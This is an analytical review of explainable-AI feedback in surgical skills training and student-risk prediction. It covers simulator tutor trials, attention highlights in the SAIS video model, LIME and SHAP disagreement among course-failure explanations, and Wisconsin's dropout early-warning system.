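Over the four practice operations with feedback, the AI voice group received 1,464 instructions, the scripted group 1,183 and the adapted group 728. That is about 49, 41 and 26 per student, or one every 25 seconds with the AI voice and one every 46 seconds with the adapted messages. Students received an instruction only when ICEMS detected an error, so Davidovic and colleagues interpret fewer instructions as fewer errors.

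Excessive aspirator force was the most common error in every group. The table shows the estimated number of instructions about it per student.

| Group | Second operation | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI voice | 3.84 | 3.84 | 3.32 | 4.14 |
| Scripted instructor | 3.94 | 3.81 | 3.55 | 3.17 |
| Adapted message | 3.92 | 2.29 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

All three groups made this error equally often when feedback began. The adapted group then more than halved its errors, while students who heard the AI voice had not improved by the end. The order of priority cannot explain the fall. Aspirator force comes last, so other errors can hide it, but the adapted group received fewer instructions overall, so other errors should have hidden it less often.

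The script for this error was "Try to decrease the amount of force you are applying with your aspirator." A student who hears it knows which way to adjust, but must guess by how much, and may not know why she is pressing so hard. An instructor might see that she is pushing the aspirator into the tumour and tell her to rely on the suction instead. The script for bleeding, "Careful control of bleeding will improve your performance," is even less helpful because it gives a goal but no action. From the first operation with feedback, the adapted group received fewer bleeding instructions, at 0.16 per student compared with 0.88 for the AI voice and 0.78 for the scripted residents.

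This pattern is the best evidence in either paper that the content of the message mattered, but it comes from one resident's teaching, and neither paper reports what he said. Pugh and colleagues point out that the trial did not fully explore the instructors' tone, emphasis, praise or eye contact, and call for research that records them. Giglio and colleagues recorded the sessions and are studying which instructions worked best. The resident's words seemed to work, but developers won't know which of them to use in their own explanations until the team publishes that analysis.

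Forceps force was the exception, with no significant difference between the groups in the simulator's recordings. Davidovic and colleagues suggest that students in every group learned the right amount of force because the software told them when they used too little as well as too much. They propose the same approach for other metrics. It would work much like a target range.

### Replacing an instructor or informing one

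*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction on learning simulated general surgical skills* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of the available trials. It distinguishes AI that replaces an expert from AI that gives an expert data or supplements the expert's teaching. Its statistical analysis covers four studies with 268 participants, including all three McGill trials.

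They find no clear difference in the software's score when AI is used as a replacement. The pooled advantage for AI was 0.25, with a confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.76, and it came entirely from the trial of the earlier tutor. Without that trial, the difference was 0.00 (−0.10 to 0.10). Expert ratings favoured AI by 0.20 points on a seven-point scale, but 80 per cent of the weight came from a study of suturing with a high risk of bias, and the result was no longer significant when any one study was left out. Students taught by AI also reported more mental effort that did not contribute to learning.

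Hanna and colleagues recommend combining AI with human teaching, but they do not calculate a separate result for AI that informs an instructor. Their pooled figure of 0.00 covers 63 students taught by AI and 61 taught by experts. These numbers match the 2024 trial plus the AI voice and scripted groups of the 2025 trial, so the analysis appears to count residents who read out the AI's sentences as expert instruction and to omit the informed instructor, a resident who could use the alerts as he saw fit. The paper also describes the 2025 system as producing a report after the procedure, but the residents received alerts during it.

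A trial of AI that informs an instructor should, by Hanna and colleagues' own definition, compare an expert who has the data with one who does not. The 2025 trial did not make that comparison. The suturing study added AI to expert tutoring, and Hanna and colleagues report that interns who had more AI sessions scored higher. But those interns used the AI to assess themselves, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of giving data to instructors.

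A second review reaches a similar conclusion about replacing instructors with AI. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2026) pooled three trials with 281 participants and found no significant difference in technical performance between AI and human teaching. It excluded teaching that combined the two, so it leaves open how well the combination works. Like the first review, it counted the scripted residents in the 2025 trial as human teaching. It found slightly less mental effort with AI, whereas Hanna and colleagues found more unproductive mental effort, so a training programme should not choose either approach on those grounds.

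Giglio and colleagues recommend that experts first explain the goals of an operation and use the AI's error data in later sessions. They base this partly on another trial from their laboratory, in which the AI tutor's feedback improved performance when it followed expert instruction. This order makes sense for beginners, who need to know what they are trying to do before an alert about force can help them much. It is still unknown whether the alerts improve an instructor's own teaching. A programme with several instructors could test this by switching the indicators off for half of their students.

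## Highlighted video as an explanation of surgical skill scores

The McGill tutors rely on a simulator that records force and bleeding. Real operations seldom provide such measurements, but robotic surgery always produces video, so several groups have trained models to score skill from video alone. These models often explain a score by highlighting the frames they weighted most. The highlights show an instructor where to look, but she still has to work out what went wrong and what the trainee should do about it. The highlighted frames also may not be the ones that produced the score.

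### How SAIS scores a stitch

The surgical AI system SAIS scores two skills in the robot-assisted removal of a cancerous prostate. After removing the gland, the surgeon joins the bladder to the urethra with up to 24 stitches. For each stitch, the surgeon grasps the needle with a robotic instrument (needle handling) and pushes it through the tissue (needle driving). In *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) trained SAIS on clips of about 20 to 30 seconds from the University of Southern California (USC). They then applied it to clips from St. Antonius Hospital in Gronau, Germany, and Houston Methodist Hospital.

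SAIS labels each clip "low skill" or "high skill". Human raters set the correct labels using strict rules. Needle handling is low skill if the surgeon grasps the needle three or more times. Needle driving is low skill if the surgeon adjusts the needle four or more times, or pulls it back out the way it went in.

The software converts each frame, and the movement between frames, into a list of numbers. An *attention* mechanism gives every frame a weight and combines the frames into one summary of the clip, which the model uses to calculate the probability of high skill. The highlights are the attention weights in the model's final layer. Kiyasseh and colleagues chose that layer because they expected its weights to be most strongly linked to the score.

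### Why attention need not show the cause

In simplified form, the summary of a clip is

$$v = \sum_t a_t h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the model's description of frame $t$ and $a_t$ is the attention weight on that frame. The weights add up to 1. A highlight shows only $a_t$, but a frame's effect on the score also depends on what $h_t$ contains.

Suppose a clip has three moments and a negative score means low skill. All the figures are invented.

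| Moment | Attention weight | Evidence in the frames | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Second | 0.3 | +1 | +0.3 |
| Third | 0.2 | −4 | −0.8 |
| Score | | | −1.0 |

The software would highlight the first moment. But if we delete that moment and divide its weight proportionally between the other two, the score is still −1.0. Deleting the third moment, which has the least attention, raises the score to −0.25, so the instructor would have watched the wrong part of the clip.

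In a model with several layers, the final layer's description of each frame already includes information from other frames, so a high weight on second 12 may reflect something that happened at second 3.

Researchers have debated whether attention explains a model's predictions mostly in relation to text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that very different attention weights could give equivalent predictions. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) changed the weights in trained models and concluded that attention predicts an input's importance only "noisily". *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that the alternative weights performed poorly on a simple diagnostic test. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) isolated a part of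 the attention weights that does have a causal role in some language tasks. Attention is therefore sometimes a good guide, but a developer has to demonstrate this for the model in question.

### How closely the highlights matched human marks

Kiyasseh and colleagues tested whether the highlights matched the seconds that people marked. Two trained raters watched clips already labelled low-skill and marked the seconds in which the surgeon broke the rules. They practised until their marks overlapped by more than 80 per cent, and the researchers kept only the seconds that both had marked, typically about 30 per cent of a clip. The researchers call the raters human experts, although the team that labelled the clips consisted of medical students and surgical residents.

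Precision and recall measure how well the software's highlights match the raters' marks. Precision is the share of highlighted frames that the raters also marked, and recall is the share of the raters' marked frames that the software highlighted. If the raters mark 9 seconds of a 30-second clip and the software highlights 12 seconds, 6 of which overlap, precision is 50 per cent and recall is 67 per cent. Highlighting more of the clip raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes this trade-off in one number, with 1 for a perfect match.

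At USC, the AUPRC was 0.488 for needle handling and 0.428 for needle driving. Kiyasseh and colleagues say that the highlights "often align, albeit imperfectly" with those of human raters. That is generous, because random highlighting would score about 0.30 if the raters marked 30 per cent of the frames. On that assumption, the needle-handling highlights achieved roughly a quarter of the possible improvement over chance, and the needle-driving highlights less than a fifth.

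For needle handling, the match was better at Houston (AUPRC 0.551) and Gronau (0.629) than at USC, even though the model was not trained on clips from either hospital. Kiyasseh and colleagues suggest this may be because USC had more novices, who make a wider range of movements. The AUPRC also depends on the share of frames that the raters marked, so the same model would score higher at a hospital where surgeons spent longer regrasping the needle.

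### Better explanations for some surgeons than for others

An average can hide worse explanations for some groups of trainees, a difference Kiyasseh and colleagues call explanation bias. When they divided the needle-handling clips by the size of the patient's prostate, the AUPRC at USC was about 0.54 for smaller glands and 0.47 for larger ones. At Gronau it was 0.63 for both, and at Houston the highlights were better for larger glands (0.63 compared with 0.58). In a training laboratory where medical students stitched a gel model, the highlights matched the raters' marks less closely for men than for women.

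Prostate size is an odd way to group surgeons, since the same surgeon operates on patients with large and small prostates. Still, an instructor could easily misread the effect. If the highlights are poor for difficult cases, a trainee who happens to get those cases gets worse feedback.

The scores are also more reliable for some surgeons than for others. A companion paper, *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023), reports how often a low-skill label was correct. For needle driving at Houston, it was correct about 57 per cent of the time for surgeons with no more than 100 robotic operations and 80 per cent for more experienced ones. At USC, the low-skill labels were more reliable for the less experienced surgeons (85 compared with 75 per cent). Only five surgeons contributed the Houston clips, so those figures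 could change a great deal with a few more. But since the two hospitals differed in which group received the more reliable labels, a training programme cannot assume that another hospital's fairness check applies to its own trainees.

### Training the model to highlight what people expect

To improve the match, the researchers added a module called TWIX (training with explanations). It uses the model's description of each frame to estimate whether a rater would have marked that frame. Training adjusts the whole system to reduce errors in the skill label and the estimated marks at the same time. The TWIX estimates can then replace attention as the source of the highlights.

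The table shows the AUPRC for needle handling. Kiyasseh and colleagues used only USC clips for training.

| Hospital | Attention before TWIX | Attention after TWIX | TWIX estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| USC | 0.488 | 0.595 | 0.677 |
| Gronau | 0.629 | 0.687 | 0.724 |
| Houston | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.697 |

With clips grouped by prostate size, the AUPRC for the worst-served group rose by 0.10 to 0.16, depending on the hospital. The researchers describe this as mitigating the bias, but the rise does not show that the gap between the groups has closed, because the other group's highlights may have improved just as much.

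Better highlights are a poor sign of more accurate scores. For needle driving, TWIX hardly changed how well the highlights matched the raters, yet the scores became slightly more accurate. At USC, the area under the curve (the chance that the model ranks a random high-skill clip above a random low-skill one) rose from 0.822 to 0.850. For needle handling, the highlights improved much more, but the area under the curve rose only from 0.849 to 0.859.

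They are also a poor sign of faithfulness. SAIS calculates the skill label from its summary of the clip, without using the TWIX estimates, which predict what a rater would mark. Suppose the model has learned to give low scores whenever the camera shakes. TWIX could still highlight the moments when the surgeon regrasped the needle, and an instructor would agree with the label without finding out about the camera. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise argue that training software to write explanations from human examples encourages plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness. For this reason, *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of another type of model, objects to calling agreement with people "accuracy". Kiyasseh and colleagues' term, "reliability", is open to the same misunderstanding.

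Training with TWIX changed the display and also moved the attention weights, which feed into the label, closer to the raters' marks. The model may have begun to rely more on the relevant frames, as the researchers intended, but agreement with the raters alone cannot confirm this.

Raters marked only clips that deserved a low label, so the study does not show what the software highlights when it wrongly gives a low label to a good performance. An instructor would most need the explanation to look suspicious in these cases, but attention weights always add up to 1, so some frames will stand out even if the surgeon did nothing wrong.

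Later work on other kinds of video applies the deletion test of faithfulness to frames. *READ* (2026) also tests the reverse, inserting frames instead of deleting them. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) uses a similar test and also looks for classifiers that stay confident when the explanation marks almost no movement as relevant. For the action "wash", the explanation kept an average of 0.8 of 8 frames while confidence remained about 90 per cent, which suggests that the classifier recognized the scene and hardly used the movement. A surgical model might judge skill from the state of the tissue instead of the surgeon's hands. Kiyasseh and colleagues did not delete the highlighted frames to see whether the label changed, but a developer with access to SAIS could.

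### What a clip leaves out

Highlights save time because an instructor reviewing 24 stitches could go straight to a few seconds of each, but she still has to decide what those seconds show. The rule for needle handling is a count of grasps, which SAIS does not report. "Five grasps, and two is the most allowed" would explain a correct low label better than any coloured timeline.

The count would also show how little the label covers. The raters' rules come from the End-to-End Assessment of Suturing Expertise (EASE). AUANews' *An Assessment Tool to Provide Targeted Feedback to Robotic Surgical Trainees* shows that EASE divides needle handling into four subskills: repositioning the needle, where along its length the surgeon holds it, the angle, and the depth of the hold. SAIS learned only from the first. A trainee who grasps the needle once at a bad angle could therefore receive a high-skill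 label, and no highlight would correct the instructor's impression. Deo, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025) have since trained models to automate more of the EASE assessment, with an area under the curve of at least 0.75 for each. With a separate score for each subskill, the instructor at least knows what the software judged.

Clips may still help trainees directly. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Video Feedback to Improve Novice Performance on Robotic Suturing Skills* (Ma, Kiyasseh and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot trial with 42 people who had never used a surgical robot. After a first round of stitching, 22 saw their AI skill assessment and selected clips of their own performance, while 20 saw random clips. Needle-handling scores then rose by 0.30 in the first group and fell by 0.02 in the second (p = 0.018). The difference in needle driving was not significant (p = 0.074), although a later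 review, *Status of the application of artificial intelligence (AI) in robotic surgical skills*, says the feedback improved both skills.

The random clips were a good control because they account for any benefit of simply watching oneself. But only one group received the assessment, so the trial cannot separate the effect of choosing the right clips from the effect of being told "low skill". Trainees also received the feedback through a screen, whereas an instructor might have used the same clips differently.

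### Feedback about the hands

Naming the movement can add what a clip lacks. Gomez, Seenivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Automated User-specific Feedback in Surgical Skill Acquisition*, tried this with 12 medical students with some suturing experience. A camera filmed them placing stitches in a practice board. The software divided each recording into five gestures, such as pulling the suture or laying the knot. For each hand and gesture, it measured how far the palm was turned and the distance between the thumb and index finger.

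It then compared the averages with those of five experts and chose the three largest differences. The six students in the explanation group saw a sentence describing each difference, for example that the right hand's orientation while pulling the suture was higher than the experts' average. Each sentence appeared beside a short clip of an expert performing that gesture. The six students in the comparison group watched an expert place a complete stitch. Both groups also saw a recording of themselves. Each student completed two trials before the feedback and two after.

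| Outcome | Explanation group | Video group | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the gap from the experts, relative to the expert value | −0.46 (−2.32 to 1.40) | +0.55 (−0.44 to 1.54) | p = 0.254 |
| Average cognitive load | 4.50 | 4.07 | p = 0.540 |
| Usefulness of the feedback, out of 5 | 3.67 | 3.42 | p = 0.677 |
| Understanding of the feedback, out of 5 | 3.58 | 3.58 | p = 0.672 |

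The brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals. The explanation group moved closer to the experts on average and the video group moved further away, but the intervals are so wide that the trial could have missed a large benefit or a large harm. Cognitive load fell from 4.63 to 3.93 between the sessions, and confidence rose from 3.58 to 4.92 out of 10, regardless of the type of feedback. The study had no group that only practised, so its results don't show that feedback caused either change, because a second session of the same task should feel easier even without feedback.

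The main measure may have added to the uncertainty. The researchers divided each gap between a student and the experts by the experts' average, and a hand held sideways has an orientation value near zero. If experts hold a hand that way during a gesture, even a small difference becomes a very large relative gap. The outcomes also included only hand measurements and the students' own ratings, so a student could have matched the experts' hand position without tying a better knot.

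The sentences partly succeed because they identify the hand, the gesture and the direction of the difference, none of which a highlighted frame specifies. An instructor would still ask whether the difference matters for this student, then translate "higher orientation" into "turn your palm up a little".

### ExpOS and named features of movement

*ExpOS* (Papo, Smoller and Laufer, 2026) combines highlights with named measurements. The system scores open surgery from 221 videos of surgical residents suturing, tying knots and closing fascia, the tough layer of tissue under the skin. It reconstructs the positions of 21 joints in each hand. One part of the model uses attention to combine the frames, as SAIS does. Another part uses statistics for the whole video, including completion time, average speed and acceleration, and the share of time that each hand or tool stays still. The final score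 depends on both parts.

SHAP then divides credit for the score among the named statistics. For closing fascia, completion time mattered most, with shorter times raising the score. Holding the forceps still for longer also raised it, while greater hand acceleration lowered it. An instructor can understand this list without help, unlike "Feature 382" in the helicopter study. However, the list omits the attention part's contribution, so a trainee could have ordinary statistics and a low score that nothing in the list explains.

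The model's scores correlated with the faculty's ratings at 0.78 for fascia, 0.68 for knots and 0.62 for suturing. Each test set contained only 22 or 23 videos, so the true correlation for fascia could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The paper also reports that the model explains 58 to 74 per cent of the variation in ratings. By the usual definition of explained variation, correlations of this size allow at most 39 to 61 per cent on the same videos, so the correlations are safer to rely on.

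As with the McGill tutor's metrics, a feature that predicts skill is not necessarily worth teaching. A resident who responds to "completion time" by hurrying may make more unnecessary movements. An instructor could use the list as a prompt, for example to look for the repeated movements that slowed an attempt. She would need the video to find them, and the attention highlights would be her only guide to it.

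Papo and colleagues describe the feedback as actionable but report no instructor or trainee using it. They checked the SHAP explanations by calculating them on the test videos and plotting the results. They justify the attention highlights by analogy with language models, where the value of attention as an explanation is still disputed. They do not report deleting frames to test whether the highlights explain the scores. A useful first trial would give instructors the same videos with ExpOS highlights, with random highlights and with no highlights, and compare the faults they identify and the exercises they choose.

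## Risk estimates for students likely to fail

When a model predicts that a student will fail, the tutor has no recording to check, unlike an instructor who doubts the score for a stitch and can watch the video again. The tutor must use the estimate and its explanation to decide whether and how to step in. Most research on these explanations comes from online courses, where the platform records every click.

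### What a course model works from

In *Evaluating the Explainers* (2022), Swamy, Radmehr and colleagues trained a separate neural network for each of five online courses run by EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Each network receives 42 measurements per student per week.

| Group | Measurements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | 3 | Average delay before the student watches a new lecture |
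| Engagement | 13 | Total time spent on problems |
| Control of videos | 22 | Share of the available videos that the student replayed |
| Participation | 4 | Videos watched ahead of the course schedule |

A ten-week course produces 420 inputs for each student. The network combines them into a probability of passing, and the risk estimate is 100 per cent minus that probability. For a course on digital signal processing, the balanced accuracy was 93.9 per cent. This measure averages the accuracy for students who passed and the accuracy for students who failed, so a program that predicted failure for everyone would get 50 per cent.

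The researchers first removed the easiest cases, students whose failure a simple model could already predict from the first two weeks' assignments, which reduced the data from 75,992 students to 19,805. But for the main comparisons the networks also used clicks from the whole course, so their estimates would have come too late to help anyone, and a tutor in week 3 could not use an explanation that points to week 9.

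### Five explanations of the same prediction

Swamy and colleagues then used five methods to explain the predictions for 100 students per course: LIME, two ways of calculating SHAP values, and two counterfactual methods. One counterfactual method, DiCE, searches for several small changes to a student's record that would reverse the prediction. The other, CEM, looks for what must stay absent from the record for the prediction to hold.

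For the signal processing course, LIME gave high importance to a few inputs, all from the second half. CEM also picked out behaviour in the first week. The five methods' lists of the five most important inputs contained 13 different inputs in total, compared with five if the methods had fully agreed.

The researchers measured disagreement in several ways. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two methods rank the inputs:

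$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of input $i$. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Suppose two methods rank five inputs for the same student (the ranks are invented).

| Input | First method | Second method | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on problems | 1 | 2 | 1 |
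| Videos watched | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Delay before lectures | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Number of sessions | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Weekend clicks | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. A tutor has time for only a few items, so the overlap at the top of the lists may matter more to her. The two methods' top-three lists share two inputs and contain four distinct inputs in total, so their overlap, measured by Jaccard similarity, is 2/4 = 0.5.

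Another measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, compares how much importance each method gives to each input. It can detect when one method gives almost all the importance to a single input while another spreads it widely, even if both rank the inputs in the same order. Swamy and colleagues also plotted the explanations so that similar ones appeared close together. The points clustered by method, not by course, so the choice of method influenced the explanation more than the course and its students did.

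Some of this disagreement is harmless, because LIME normally keeps only ten inputs and a counterfactual method measures something different from SHAP. But the comparison also ignored whether each input raised or lowered the estimate, and methods can disagree about that too. In a second study, which compared pairs of courses, LIME linked starting quizzes early to passing, while SHAP linked it to failing. A tutor could therefore encourage or discourage the habit depending on which method's chart she saw.

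The researchers judged which methods were right using the order in which the signal processing course teaches its topics. Week 5 builds on weeks 3 and 4, and all three methods they tested gave some weight to behaviour in week 4 when explaining results in week 5. Week 9 builds on weeks 5 and 6, but LIME's explanations did not seem to reflect this dependence. However, the check measures plausibility, because it assumes the network relies on the same connections as the curriculum. If the network predicted week 9 without using weeks 5 and 6, leaving them out of the explanation was correct.

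### Which explanation educators trusted

The second study, *Trusting the Explainers* (Swamy, Du and colleagues, 2022), asked university teachers to choose between explanations. The researchers interviewed 26 teachers, using the first five interviews as a pilot and analyzing the other 21. Each teacher compared three unlabelled explanations for each of two courses. One came from LIME, one from SHAP, and the third was a decoy that deliberately presented signs of passing as signs of failing.

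The table shows how many teachers trusted each explanation most. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Course | LIME | SHAP | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, part online and part in class | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Programming, fully online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, fully online | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Geomatics, fully online | 9 | 0 | 2 |

Teachers chose the decoy explanation 12 times out of 42, or 29 per cent, where random choice would have given 33 per cent. For the online programming course, they chose the decoy more often than either of the other two explanations. The teachers were experienced in technical subjects and more than half had taught an online course, so expertise does little to protect teachers from choosing a wrong explanation.

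Only three of the 21 preferred the same method for both courses. The researchers had shuffled the labels, so nobody could have stayed with one method on purpose, but the result does show that neither LIME nor SHAP looked consistently more convincing. Swamy and colleagues suggest that teachers may have picked whichever explanation confirmed their existing beliefs. The evidence for this is weak, because the inputs teachers had selected beforehand matched their chosen explanation only 26 per cent of the time.

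The charts showed averages across many students, so the study tested global explanations. A tutor who knows the student might notice that a local explanation is wrong, or might find a wrong one even more persuasive.

Despite their disagreements, 18 of the 21 teachers used the results to suggest at least one improvement to a course, such as spreading problems more evenly over the weeks. Swamy and colleagues therefore call the explanations actionable. That is a weak standard, because nobody tried the improvements, and a teacher can get a sensible idea from a misleading chart. Teachers also struggled because the charts could not show whether watching more videos would help a student pass.

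Swamy's thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, turns to models with built-in explanations, including one that uses only some of the inputs for each student. Such a model removes the need to choose between LIME and SHAP, but it still doesn't show a tutor whether changing an input would help.

### Testing a ranking by removing inputs

Researchers can learn which inputs a model needs by removing them, but not from teachers' preferences. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, using two datasets from ASSISTments, an online tutoring platform. Knowledge tracing predicts from a student's earlier answers whether the student will answer a question correctly. They gave a model 13 named inputs, such as the student's accuracy on the same skill and the difficulty of the question, and ranked the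 inputs with SHAP.

They first checked stability by training the model 15 times on different samples of students and comparing the rankings. They also compared two versions of SHAP that treat unknown values differently. The average rank correlations were between 0.989 and 1.000. In the smaller data set, for example, the two versions differed only in the order of the second and third of 13 inputs, which gives a correlation of 0.995. Some of this agreement was expected because the samples overlapped.

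To test faithfulness, the researchers removed the highest-ranked inputs, retrained the model and measured how much worse its predictions got. They compared this with removing the same number of inputs at random. The table shows the area under the curve, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Inputs removed | Larger data set, top-ranked | Larger data set, random | Smaller data set, top-ranked | Smaller data set, random |
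|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.780 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 0.762 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.688 | 0.594 | 0.710 |

Removing the top-ranked inputs hurt the predictions more every time, so the ranking is informative. But two simpler rankings performed about as well, so the test gives no particular reason to prefer SHAP.

If the software only blanks out an input, the model receives a record unlike any in its training data, and its predictions may be worse for that reason alone. Retraining the model without the input avoids this problem but produces a different model. If two inputs carry the same information, the new model can use the second when the first is missing, so the first will seem to matter little even if the original model depended on it.

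The study's most useful lesson for instructors comes from a mistake the researchers found and corrected. The source file for the smaller data set listed a question once for every skill it involved. These copies were adjacent, so a student's answer to a question could be counted among her earlier answers. This made recent accuracy look like the most important of the 13 inputs. The researchers had grouped recent accuracy with the time between practice sessions, under "recency and spacing", so the ranking seemed to support spreading practice out.

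After Padi and colleagues removed the copies, recent accuracy fell to fifth place. Removing the recency and spacing group now lowered the area under the curve by 0.005, compared with 0.080 before. They moved recent accuracy into a different group and withdrew the advice about spaced practice. A teacher would probably have accepted that advice, because research on learning supports spacing. In the removal test, the model's results had improved slightly without its second most important input, which was a warning sign. Anyone who adds up attributions by competency could make the same grouping mistake.

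All these tests concern the ranking across all students. Padi and colleagues did not test whether the explanation for one student is stable or faithful. They call such tests the most important work still to do, because an instructor would see the explanations for individual students. These explanations can also tell teachers what they would already know. In one example, the model gave a struggling student an 11 per cent chance of answering correctly, mainly because of her low accuracy on recent questions and on the same skill.

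### A warning sign that is not a cause

Even a faithful explanation can suggest a useless remedy. In a hypothetical example, 200 students take an online course, and half of them work long hours in paid jobs.

| Paid work | Logins | Students | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long hours | Few | 80 | 48 |
| Long hours | Many | 20 | 12 |
| Short hours or none | Few | 20 | 2 |
| Short hours or none | Many | 80 | 8 |

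Of the 100 students who seldom log in, 50 fail, compared with 20 of the 100 who log in often. A model that uses only login frequency will therefore estimate a 50 per cent risk for the first group and a 20 per cent risk for the second, and "few logins" faithfully explains the higher estimate.

But logins make no difference to the risk of failing once we know how much a student works. Students who work long hours fail 60 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent, however often they log in. In this example, long hours cause both the missed logins and the failures.

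Now suppose the college makes everyone log in every day, and 70 students still fail, as before. The model gives all 200 students a risk of 20 per cent, so it predicts 40 failures. The college also can no longer use the model to identify the students it previously gave a 60 per cent risk, because their estimates are now the same as everyone else's.

Counterfactual methods such as DiCE would not reveal the problem, because they only run altered records through the model. In this example, changing "few" logins to "many" lowers the estimated risk from 50 to 20 per cent, so the test succeeds. But the model learned from students who chose to log in often, usually because they had the time, so the lower estimate may not apply to a student who logs in because a tutor says to.

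Students also could not achieve some of the altered records. Software can raise the number of logins and leave the time spent on videos and problems unchanged, whereas a student who logs in more will probably change all three. It can also alter activity from week 2 when the course has reached week 8, and the student can no longer change that activity.

Knowing about the paid work would help a tutor ask better questions, but it would not be enough to decide what to do. Money problems might cause both the long hours and the failures, in which case shorter hours could make things worse. The reliable way to find out whether a remedy works is to give it to a random selection of the flagged students and compare their results with those of the rest. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that predicting a student's results does not improve them unless someone acts, for example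 by providing tutoring or financial support. Either might be a sensible response to a 50 per cent risk, so knowing the risk does not help the tutor choose between them.

A warning sign can still help a tutor decide whom to talk to first. Of the 100 students in the example who seldom log in, 80 work long hours, so a tutor who called these students would usually find the real difficulty.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

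The US state of Wisconsin used risk estimates to decide which pupils needed attention. Its Dropout Early Warning System estimated the chance that pupils in grades 5 to 8 (roughly ages 10 to 14) would finish high school on time. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools received a list with each pupil's name labelled green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high.

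*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with records of about 215,000 pupils. The labels separated pupils well. Almost 97 per cent of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent for moderate risk and just under 70 per cent for high risk. The area under the curve was 0.80. Most high-risk pupils graduated anyway, which could mean that the warning was wrong or that somebody helped them in time.

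The percentages behind the labels were much less reliable, because they consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating, and did so more for White pupils. Among pupils with an 80 per cent graduation rate, the predicted chance was about 35 per cent for White pupils and nearly 60 per cent for non-White pupils. A counsellor who worked down the list from the lowest score would therefore reach White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally likely to graduate. She could not see this from an explanation of one pupil's score.

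Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by comparing pupils just either side of the cutoff between them. Pupils whose predicted chance of graduating was just below about 75.5 per cent were labelled high risk, while those just above it were labelled moderate. The two groups are almost identical apart from the label, so a difference in their graduation rates should show the label's effect.

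| Change of label | Pupils compared | Effect on graduation, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 (−2.0 to 11.6) |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 (−2.7 to 7.1) |

The brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals. A gain of 4.8 points would be worthwhile. It is roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school with a below-average graduation rate and one with a rate well above average. But both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. The method also covers only pupils near a boundary, so it cannot show whether the warnings helped those at greatest risk, whom a teacher might have noticed without any software.

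### Individual pupils or whole schools

The system used more than 40 inputs, some about the pupil, such as test scores, and others about the school and district. Perdomo and colleagues found that most of the system's ability to predict graduation came from the school and district information. Among pupils in the same school environment, the available facts about individuals were only weakly related to who graduated. Five schools accounted for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts.

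Perdomo and colleagues therefore propose directing help to pupils in struggling schools and districts without calculating individual scores, and argue that this would raise graduation rates at least as much. Perdomo told The Markup in 2023 that it would also be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". They kept the argument in the paper's 2025 conference version.

The argument depends on help working equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. This may be true of extra funding or smaller classes, but not of a reading course that only some pupils need. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying their results to places unlike Wisconsin, whose schools are highly segregated by income and race.

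Who can act on an explanation depends on the factor involved. A teacher can do little about "attends an underfunded school", but a state education department can. A flight school could look for similar causes by comparing failure rates between its bases. If most failures came from one base, the school would first examine the instruction, aircraft and scheduling there before planning extra sessions for individual trainees.

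### Whether staff act on the warnings

Wisconsin's system ran from 2012 to 2023. About two-thirds of the state's schools regularly logged in to see the labels, which shows interest but not whether counsellors did anything differently. The state recommended attending to high-risk pupils first and offered training. However, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools had no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received as a result.

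Without those records, the uncertain effect on graduation has several possible explanations. Schools may have ignored the warnings, acted on them in ways that did not work, or helped many pupils who would have received help anyway. Each calls for a different response, and better explanations of the scores would address only some of them.

Trials elsewhere suggest that putting warnings into practice is difficult. Perdomo and colleagues describe a 2014 trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students across three Midwestern states. Roughly half of the schools were randomly assigned to introduce a warning system. After a year, slightly fewer students in those schools were chronically absent, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades, and the schools had found it hard to introduce. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

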